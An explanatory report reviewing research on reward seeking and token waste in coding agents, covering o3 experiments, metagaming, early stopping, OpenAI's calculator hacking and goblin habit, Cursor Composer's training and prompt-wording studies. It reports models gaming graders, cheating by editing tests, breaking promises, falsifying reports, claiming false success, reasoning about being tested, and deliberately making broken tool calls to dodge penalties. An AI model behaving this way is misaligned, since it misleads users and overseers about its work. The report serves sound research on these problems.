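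Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much the behavior of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. They used this dependence as their measure of reward seeking. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt gave unreliable results, partly because models sometimes suspected a test and reasoned about what the evaluator really wanted. The researchers therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks set in a world where the grader had that preference. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to copy.

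A model that learns only that the grader prefers a coding style may adopt the style because it infers that users prefer it too. To separate the two motives, the researchers gave each copy of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. One copy believed that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy believed the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over users.

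The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and *p*₂ is the share when users prefer them. If the shares were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 0.847 − (−0.405) ≈ 1.25. A gap of zero means that swapping the beliefs made no difference, and a negative gap means that the model followed the users' preference.

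The researchers did the same with quotation marks and error handling, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of users. As controls, they also set these other authorities against one another. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in one training run. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

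To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it placed the user-pleasing version slightly closer to the grader than to users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

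### Later versions followed the grader more often

The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest o3 checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The controls changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew, where 0.5 means growth and decline are equally likely.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
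|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding that requires a broken promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary agentic coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence of growth is weak on the ordinary agentic tasks, 133 programming exercises that are the closest to everyday work. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such tasks may prompt less thought about graders, or that the model seldom recalled the documents while doing them. Ten of the 14 sets were scenarios with an ethical conflict, added because the researchers expected ambiguous situations to prompt more reasoning about grading. The average therefore probably overstates the effect on routine bug fixes.

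The largest differences concerned honesty. In the broken-promise task, an agent needs a tool but can get access only by promising never to use it. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the latest checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of attempts. With the preferences reversed, it did so in 9%. For the earliest checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The difference also grew in a task where the agent could falsify reports to a regulator.

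Later checkpoints recalled the documents more often in their reasoning, which could explain part of the increase. The increase remained when the researchers counted only attempts in which the model recalled a preference correctly, although few attempts from the earliest checkpoint qualified. It also remained when they compared attempts with reasoning of similar length. This is good evidence that o3 became more responsive to beliefs about graders, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

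The quote-style result is only indirect evidence about token overuse, because single quotes use no more tokens than double quotes. Some of the other behavior in these experiments was closer to needless work. One checkpoint added unrelated text-processing code to its solution because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. In tests designed to draw out reward seeking, checkpoints looked for or opened the grader in up to a third of attempts. These searches don't benefit the user who pays for them. In another test, which Højmark and colleagues describe in their summary of the work, a late checkpoint answered a request for a random odd number with 4 because stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

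The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b also tried to look things up unnecessarily. Højmark and colleagues asked it, in a chat with no tools, about a coding preference it had learned from the documents. In 23 of 96 attempts it gave no usable answer, typically because it tried to consult something unavailable, such as project files or the web. The researchers attribute this to a learned tendency to hunt for information about graders. But it could also be a habit from coding tasks, where looking through the project usually helps, and such a habit requires no belief about a grader.

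### Reasoning about grading during training

Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for reasoning about graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, did this for part of o3's training. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. During training aimed at ability, the model mentioned being in an alignment test in a growing share of its attempts at such tests, from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included none of them. On tests of ability, the share of attempts in which it mentioned being in an alignment test stayed at zero, but metagaming overall increased on both kinds of test.

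Later training, which included work on alignment, had mixed effects on metagaming:

| Test | End of ability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The impossible coding task is the test most relevant to coding agents. Researchers give the agent a software issue that it can't resolve and check whether it falsely claims success. In one attempt, the model considered whether hidden tests might examine its workaround. Such a guess can lead to more work, because an agent that expects thorough hidden tests has a reason to handle unusual inputs, which the user probably wants too. It can also lead to less work if the agent expects a shallow check.

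Reasoning about a grader also uses tokens, but it doesn't necessarily make the model's reasoning longer overall. In the log-falsification test, metagaming increased steadily during ability training while total reasoning length stayed about the same, so thoughts about grading apparently replaced other thoughts. Reasoning about graders is also rare in real use.

Anthropic tested the effect of grader awareness more directly by suppressing internal activity associated with it in Claude Fable 5. A reader's comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Suppression lowered the model's reward in training environments and reduced three behaviors that Anthropic believed graders encouraged. It mainly affected habits of style and presentation that were "not even obviously desirable". An unrequested summary could be such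 a habit, but rereading a file has little to do with presentation. Anthropic also found that making the training environments look more like real use changed some of these coding behaviors, even though it reduced grader awareness only modestly, if at all, so the behaviors don't depend on grader awareness alone.

A similar experiment, *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, pushed a model's internal activity toward or away from the idea of automated grading. Performance on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, did not differ significantly between the two directions. This result is about task success, not the number of tokens used. A commenter on the post also objected that the method confused who grades the work with what the grader rewards.

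### Agents that stop too soon

A guess about the grader can also lead an agent to do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu describes a pattern from training and evaluating large agents. An agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy tests, and stops as soon as they pass. It leaves unusual inputs untested and the user's real requirement unmet. In an extreme example that Fu takes from DeepMind's research, an agent writes a test that checks whether an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list.

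In Fu's account, the agent aims for the lowest standard that it thinks will pass. Fu doesn't consider this reward hacking, because the agent doesn't alter the official tests, hardcode their expected answers or tamper with the reward. Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, and that forcing the agent to continue in a loop, or giving it better training examples, helps a lot. But Fu says the reason for the behavior remains unclear. A forced loop would help whether the agent had guessed that its grader was shallow or had learned to stop at the first passing test.

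Ryan Greenblatt's broader argument in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) draws mostly on experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in long autonomous runs on difficult research tasks. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models stopped early, left out the harder parts and reported success. When asked to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can handle several operations without waiting for each to finish, Opus 4.5 added new versions of most functions but didn't make the program use them. It did none of the planned testing and described the result as an "additive approach".

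The models avoided testing their software as a whole and preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing. Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking, or trying to look successful, possibly at the expense of being successful. Greenblatt guesses that it comes mainly from poor grading during reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check.

Greenblatt expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary software work that a user follows closely. He also gave about a 70% chance that they would shrink greatly within a year, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The observations are therefore better evidence of what training can produce than of how often current agents stop early.

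### Can one account explain both too much and too little work?

Agents can act on a guess about their grader if training rewarded them for looking finished and careful. Suppose an agent's patch contains a hidden fault in 20% of runs. If a test of the whole program always revealed the fault, and the agent could then repair half the faulty patches, running the test would raise the share of working patches from 80% to 90%.

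Now suppose that a grader can't find the fault itself. It approves 90% of patches with no known problem and rejects every patch with a known fault. Without the test, the grader approves 90% of runs. With the test, 10% of runs end with a known fault that the agent couldn't repair, so approval falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Training with this grader would discourage the agent from running a test that makes the software better. Rerunning narrow tests that have just passed would almost never reveal a fault, and it may make the work look more careful.

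The same reasoning applies to other actions:

| Action | Effect on real success | Effect on apparent success | What rewarding appearances would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fault that visible tests catch | Positive | Positive | Useful work |
| Rerunning passing tests in front of a grader | None | Positive | Too much work |
| Writing a long summary | None | Positive | Too much work |
| Running a test that may reveal a hidden fault | Positive | Negative | Too little work |
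| Handling an input that no grader will check | Positive | None | Too little work, if effort has a cost |
| Rereading a file unseen | None | None | No clear prediction |

The claim that agents act on a guess about their grader has to predict beforehand which tasks will lead to extra tests and which to missing ones. Otherwise, extra tests could count as evidence that an agent is trying to look careful, missing tests as evidence that it is trying to look finished, and no trajectory could count against the claim.

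Under one version of the account, agents would do extra checking on small tasks with tests they can run, because the work is soon done and another passing test carries little risk. On large tasks that are hard to check, they would stop early and report confidently, because the remaining work is long and may expose failures. Greenblatt's observations fit the prediction for large tasks, but they also inspired the account, so they aren't an independent test of it. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case that fits, in which a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files and it delivered a full report on all of them after opening only 11.

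If the account is right, agents should also waste tokens mainly on actions the grader can see, so it poorly explains repeated file reads if the grader sees only the final patch. It also has trouble explaining the coding experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues, where token use rose even though the success-only reward depended on tests of the patch and an agent couldn't earn more by displaying diligence. The agents might have brought a mistaken guess about graders from earlier training, but this reward gave them no reason to act on it more often.

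Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist whom Nolan interviewed, offers a different account with two opposing pressures. Human raters preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to keep going. Developers then trained models to be concise to cut costs, and when they went too far, models did less than users had asked. On this view, the amount of work an agent does depends on how its developer balances the two pressures, and the agent doesn't have to be trying to make its work look good. A penalty that makes giving up score higher than continuing would have a similar effect.

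These accounts predict different behavior from the same model. If two pressures in training set a general level of effort, a model that works too little on one kind of task should tend to work too little on others. If the model is trying to look good to its grader, it should do too much where extra work is visible and safe, and too little where extra work is risky or unseen. On similar tasks, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 skip parts of the work when it had no thorough checklist and spend too much time on unproductive steps when it had one. This is evidence more for the effect of instructions than for either account of training.

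### Ability, habit and stated motives

Some early stopping may be a failure of ability. An agent can lose track of a requirement during a long run, or fail to notice that its tests are too easy. Greenblatt doesn't rule this out for many of the examples. When asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the agent usually answered at once that it had not, which suggests that it often had the necessary information. But the question prompts the agent to compare its work with the instructions, which it may not have done before it stopped.

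Where the models stopped suggests another cause. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window of 200,000 tokens. Greenblatt suggests that a length penalty, or failed training runs that exceeded the limit, could have taught it to finish early. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000, so running out of room can't fully explain the stopping. A habit of wrapping up after a lot of work could explain it in both models.

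Habit is a serious alternative to reward-seeking explanations in general. An agent could learn to stop at the first passing test, or to run the tests once more before finishing, without any idea of who grades it. Greenblatt takes a middle position, attributing much of the behavior to a "kludge" of motivations that did well in training rather than to a single coherent aim. Such a mixture could easily produce wasteful checks on one task and premature stopping on another. But this explanation makes even fewer firm predictions than apparent-success-seeking, since almost any set of habits would fit it.

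Anthropic researchers deliberately built a model that learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training, while concealing that it did so. The original version of this model also adopted behaviors that training had never reinforced, because it believed reward models liked them. Since the researchers created this tendency on purpose, the result shows that a model's beliefs about its grader can produce useless features, but not that this happens in commercial coding agents.

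The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of motive. When Greenblatt questioned Opus 4.5 about deadlines it had invented, the model said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this explanation little more weight than another model's reading of the transcript. Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly say they couldn't read the reason for o3's misbehavior directly from its chain of thought. A lack of stated reasoning is also hard to interpret. In the log-falsification test, where metagaming fell to 2.7%, the model may have learned better reasons for acting honestly, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

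None of these studies measured token waste directly. To measure it, researchers could adapt the contrastive method by teaching one copy of an agent that graders reward a final rerun of passing tests and users dislike it, and teaching another copy the reverse. They would then count how often each copy reran passing tests without having made an edit since the last run. If the first copy did this more often, beliefs about the grader would be part of the cause. If both did it equally often, habit would be the more likely cause, but only if the agents had recalled what they were taught. Højmark and colleagues found that models did not always recall such information during a task.

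## Reports from deployed models

Companies that train commercial models can check explanations that outsiders can only guess at, because they know which rewards they used and can watch what happens after each release. OpenAI and Cursor have described several unwanted habits in their own products and traced some to a specific reward. Of the traced habits, only Cursor's involved a coding agent, and that agent mostly learned to avoid work rather than do too much of it.

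### A browser used as a calculator

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The model did arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether this behavior could have been discovered before release.

Their method replays old conversations with an unreleased model. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model with fixed instructions counts how often each known kind occurs. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast from the replays.

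Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They already knew about the behavior when they ran this test, and they describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

Predicting how often the habit would occur was harder. GPT-5.2 did it 11.0 times per 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. This was the largest error among the 20 behaviors the researchers forecast for GPT-5.4, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer. To find the source of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should reproduce the real rates. They concluded that the error came mainly from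 differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Forecasts of wasteful tool calls could have the same problem, since those calls also depend on how the tools respond.

OpenAI has only partly explained the habit. Williams and colleagues call it a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", among deceptive behaviors that earlier OpenAI research had reported in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts reward hacking as a category of deception and reports an overall deception rate of 1.6% in GPT-5.2's production traffic, well below GPT-5.1's. The phrase "to Avoid Citations" suggests that the model gained by not having to cite sources, but none of these publications connects the habit to a particular reward.

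It is also unclear whether calculator hacking wastes tokens. The arithmetic may have improved the answer, and the graders looked for misleading presentation, not needless token use. Another of the 20 behaviors, "confirmation hacking", is closer to token overuse because the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. Its rate fell from 45.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 17.6 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had predicted 22.6. None of the 20 categories covers repeated file reads or redundant tests, and the main study excluded all traffic from Codex.

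### Coding sessions and coding tests

In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees. Letting an unreleased model use real tools could have damaged live systems, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

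In principle, this method could count how often a new model rereads files or reruns tests on real requests. OpenAI notes that researchers could use it to simulate any property of a deployed model, but the published results for coding concern misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on replayed coding sessions and reports that GPT-5.5 more often acted when the user had only asked a question, and more often ignored the user's limits on what code it could change. If a user asks why a function fails and the agent rewrites and tests it, most of the tokens go to work the user did not request. OpenAI rated nearly all the misalignment in this comparison as low in severity, and its analysis does not explain these patterns.

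In tests, GPT-5.2 showed a habit that could use more tokens. When OpenAI gave it some coding tasks that did not match the project it was working in, it tended to write the whole missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI considered this arguably benign because the model was making a good-faith attempt to do what the user had asked. If that explanation is right, the behavior came from how the model interpreted the request, and training need not have rewarded extra work.

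Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2's chain of thought contained reasoning about oversight, the "metagaming" that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied in o3:

| Setting | Share with reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 0.076% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 0.84% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1.46% |
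| MonorepoBench (coding) | 16.91% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight roughly 240 times as often on SWE-bench as in ChatGPT. The SWE-bench tasks are coding tests, while the ChatGPT conversations are real and mostly not about agentic coding. The mathematics and question-answering results suggest that both differences matter. When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly all of those trajectories as tests too, but it reasoned about oversight in only about 1% of them. Coding may prompt more of this reasoning because code often has to pass tests that its author can't see. The comparison doesn't include real coding sessions, where the rate could be well above the 0.12% found in ChatGPT.

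A separate instance of GPT-5.2 read these trajectories and estimated how much such reasoning had affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 9.5 on SWE-bench, 6.5 on MonorepoBench and 0.08 in ChatGPT. These scores don't indicate whether the reasoning led the model to do more work or less.

### How a rewarded style spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a much more detailed explanation of another habit, its models' frequent use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

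A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, so they, rather than training, could account for part of the difference.

To examine the training, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but over the course of training the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if mentions had tripled from 30 to 90 per 10,000 outputs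 with the instructions, they would also have roughly tripled without them, perhaps from 1 to 3.

The habit also passed from one model to the next. OpenAI uses some model outputs as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex for the model to avoid mentioning such creatures.

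This is strong evidence that a reward changed the behavior of a released product. OpenAI could inspect the reward, see which outputs it favored and watch the habit grow. The account doesn't mention repeating the training without the reward, which would be the most direct test. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of its training data, so a later decline in those words could come from either change.

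The goblin case matters for coding agents because it documents, outside the laboratory, the kind of carry-over between settings that could turn a useful check on one project into a useless habit on another. The parallel is limited, since an odd word adds a few tokens at most and isn't a needless action. The case also makes it harder to tell from recorded runs whether a habit came from examples or from a reward. A model that reruns tests before its own reinforcement learning begins may have learned to do so from examples, but an earlier model may have written those examples after picking up the habit from a reward. Removing the reward might then leave the habit in place until developers also clean the examples.

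Developers could use OpenAI's comparison to look for causes of waste. They could check whether their reward scored attempts at the same bug higher with or without a repeated test run. If the reward depends only on the final tests and attempts with the repeated run score higher, the repeated run either contributes to success or tends to accompany it, as in the hitchhiking account. Deleting the repeated run from some attempts and letting the agent continue could help show which explanation is right.

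### Training on live users

Cursor's is the only one of these accounts in which a company traced a coding agent's actions to its reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on the responses of real users. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with it, and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks it on coding benchmarks and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

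Cursor originally left examples out of training if Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward for them. Cursor stopped this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data and counting them as negative examples.

Training probably encouraged an action it never scored by discouraging the alternatives. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its ordinary attempts average −0.4, so training makes the calls in those attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the agent could write next must add up to one, so other calls, including broken ones, become more likely. On a task the agent solves 80% of the time, ordinary attempts average +0.6, so training makes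 their calls more likely and other calls less likely.

Composer learned to make deliberately broken calls, which do nothing for the user, because of a gap in the scoring. Of the companies' accounts, this one most closely matches the idea that training can teach a coding agent useless actions. The match is imperfect because a broken call protected Composer from a penalty, whereas repeating a test run under an outcome-only reward avoids no penalty. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Composer made broken calls or how many tokens those calls used.

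Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length from training, so an agent receives no penalty for running too long. Cursor cites an earlier study in which excluding them made outputs grow too quickly, although other studies had mixed results. In the simulated training for Composer 2, Cursor kept overlong attempts in the calculation.

Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask for clarification when an edit was risky. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

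Suppose a simplified reward gives an edit 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and gives a question 0. An edit that users keep 80% of the time earns 0.6 on average, and one that they keep 40% of the time earns −0.2. The model therefore scores higher by asking a question whenever the user is more likely to reject the edit than keep it, even if the answer won't help. If a question earned −0.3 instead, asking would score higher only when the chance of the user keeping the edit was below 35%.

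Needless questions use tokens and the user's time, and they resemble the confirmation hacking that OpenAI counted in ChatGPT. But OpenAI does not report the same cause, and a model could also ask too often because it is following instructions to be careful. Composer asked questions instead of making edits, so the reward led to less coding work. This case, like the table of penalties for giving up, shows how a model can avoid a bad score by not trying.

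Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice, such as missing edits, but less so for rereading a file, which the user may never see. Users are more likely to complain about a bug than about an extra test, so training on their reactions could even favor too much checking.

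The only results in the post don't support that. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and reduced latency by 10.3%. Fewer needless steps could partly explain the lower latency, but so could shorter replies or less reasoning, and the post doesn't include token or tool-call counts.

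Another advantage of training on real use is that researchers can see how the model behaves outside a simulation. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. A habit that researchers see in simulated training may therefore be rarer or more common in the product.

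Cursor has since changed how it corrects individual actions. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one bad tool call among hundreds has very little effect on the final reward, which is an example of the credit-assignment problem. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. During training, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities for what to write next with the hint present. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

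The same technique could discourage a redundant file read, with a hint that the file is already in the conversation. Cursor used it for a range of behaviors, including coding style and communication, but gives no figures for its effect on wasted calls. Cursor's use of it is still some evidence that a reward for the final result was not specific enough to remove small faults, even though the company also penalized length.

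Some searching that looks wasteful may have earned a reward during training. Cursor made training tasks by deleting a feature from a project and asking the model to rebuild it. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover type-checker cache and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Rewarding these solutions could teach a model to search files that seem unrelated to its task. Cursor describes these cases only as examples of reward hacking in training, so it is unclear whether Composer does more of this searching in ordinary projects.

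### Which habits become public

Companies can trace a model's habit to a reward, but their accounts can't establish how common such links are. The companies choose what to investigate and publish, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors have less access to representative conversations because production data is private. Outside attention can also affect what companies explain. OpenAI published its account of the goblins after Wired reported on the strange instruction in Codex, as PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts.

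Some habits are also much easier to find than others. A program can search millions of responses for the word "goblin" and plot the result by date, but to identify a needless file read, it has to consider what the agent already knew and what it had changed since. Companies may have found few cases of rewarded overuse because such cases are rare, or because nobody had a simple way to count them.

Users' complaints can draw attention to a problem that no company has thought to measure, but they may not reveal its cause. When a user complains that an agent endlessly reads files and runs tests, the cause could be a training reward, the harness or a forgotten instruction, all of which look the same to the user.

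A user's complaint that token overuse began with a new model is weak evidence that training caused it. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior in their study varied more during the life of one model than between successive models. They caution that OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods. The user could be reacting to one of these changes, or to a change in their own projects.

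The goblin investigation began with a complaint about a different symptom, overfamiliarity, and OpenAI needed its training records to trace the cause to the reward. A complaint about a coding agent is more useful if the user attaches the full trajectory and the instructions, because others can then count the repeated calls and rule out some causes in the harness. Testing whether a reward caused the habit would still require the developer's records or a new training experiment.

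## Experiments that change the instructions, the code or the budget

Several research groups have kept a trained model fixed and changed only the wording of the request, the harness, the code or the token budget. Changing the wording or the harness often multiplied the number of tokens used on the same task. Tidier code reduced token use by a few percent, and telling an agent its budget made almost no difference.

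### The same task in different words

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (first released as *Same Task, Different Work*), Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave seven models 24 small coding tasks and varied the wording of each request. They registered their hypotheses and thresholds before seeing any results. The main analysis covers 4,644 valid runs with six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and the much smaller Pi. Hidden tests determined whether each run succeeded. According to PointFive Labs' *AI Research*, Weinberger and Hozez lead a company's research group that studies spending on AI infrastructure and publishes its data.

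The baseline request named the fault, the file to change, the acceptance criteria and the test command, and told the agent to stop when the tests passed. Other versions added a sentence or two. One asked for several approaches, a comparison of their trade-offs and then the best one, while others demanded very deep thought or absolute certainty. For each open model, Weinberger and Hozez used 16 tasks to pick the three most wasteful wordings, then tested those wordings on eight tasks they had set aside. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens on those eight tasks, as a multiple of the same model's baseline. A dash means the wording was not among that model's three.

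| Model | Several approaches | Deep thought | Certainty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.92 | 2.12 | 1.85 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.40 | 2.21 | – | 1.06 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 5.98 | 1.86 | – | 0.98 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2.44 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| Inkling | 5.08 | – | – | 1.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.18 | 2.18 | – | 0.48 |

Restating the whole task at length left reasoning at about its baseline level, so the added length of the request did not cause the increase. In a further 2,105 runs, all four paraphrases of each wasteful request increased reasoning in every model tested, which shows that the effect did not depend on one particular phrase.

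The extra reasoning did not make the agents more successful. Across 225 matched comparisons, they succeeded 96.5% of the time with the baseline request and 95.2% when asked for several approaches. With success rates this high, the study could have missed a gain of less than about 2.8 percentage points. An apparent gain of 4.8 points on hard tasks shrank to 0.4 when Weinberger and Hozez used one set of runs to decide which tasks were hard and another to measure the benefit. Comparing approaches would be most likely to help on tasks where the choice of design matters, but the benchmark has almost none of these.

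An agent that writes out several approaches when asked is following instructions, so the first column mostly shows that users can request unnecessary work. The requests for deep thought and certainty reveal more about the models because they let the agent decide what extra work to do. When asked to think deeply, the open models wrote about twice as much reasoning. But a language model that judged the reasoning, without seeing which request the agent had received, found no increase in hypotheses, verification or use of evidence from the code.

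### Extra reasoning and extra tool calls

Wording raised costs in two ways. The request for several approaches did so mainly by increasing reasoning. According to the judge, agents considered about 3.5 more approaches per run, discarded about three and carried out one. The median cost of runs with one discarded approach was about 1.9 times that of runs with none, but the median number of tool calls only rose from 7 to 8.

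Asking for certainty also added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the tests had passed, and the increase appeared in all six open models. In the most extreme case, Kimi-K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code wrote 4.13 times as many tokens when asked for certainty, although the confidence interval runs from 1.42 to 8.57.

In 94% of runs, the agent never reran tests that had already passed. Repeated test runs like those in this report's opening example were therefore uncommon on small tasks, many of which came with an instruction to stop when the tests passed.

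Runs that the judge rated as having the most needless verification had 18 times the median cost of runs with none, but made only 2.5 times as many tool calls and had a similar success rate. The cost difference does not isolate the effect of rechecking, because the comparison did not vary the amount of checking and pooled runs from both harnesses. Claude Code was far more expensive than Pi and ran more tests, so the harness could account for much of the difference.

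### Wording that keeps the useful checks

With the efficiency wording in the table's last column, the agent's instructions were to start with the failing test and the most likely files, open others only if the evidence required it, make the smallest sufficient change, run the relevant tests, and stop once the acceptance criteria were met. The success rate did not fall, and the judge found that the agent diagnosed the fault and did final checks as much as with the baseline request.

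Only GLM-5.2 reasoned much less with this wording than with the baseline. The baseline request was already precise and had its own stopping rule, so there may have been little waste to remove. The result is better evidence that asking a model to be economical can be harmless than that it saves many tokens compared with a clear request.

The same wording led to failures when the specification was ambiguous. In three of five runs, Sonnet 5 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones because it had not opened a requirements file in the project. With the baseline request, it failed in none of five runs. Five runs are very few, but the reason for the failures is clear. Weinberger and Hozez recommend telling the agent to inspect the project whenever the specification is incomplete.

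They also tested whether more reasoning helps on harder work, using 25 difficult issues from SWE-bench Verified and three settings for reasoning effort in Claude Code:

| Effort | Sonnet 5: solved | Cost per solved issue | Opus 5: solved | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | $1.76 | 17 | $0.75 |
| High | 19 | $2.32 | 18 | $1.89 |
| Extra high | 17 | $3.00 | 16 | $3.62 |

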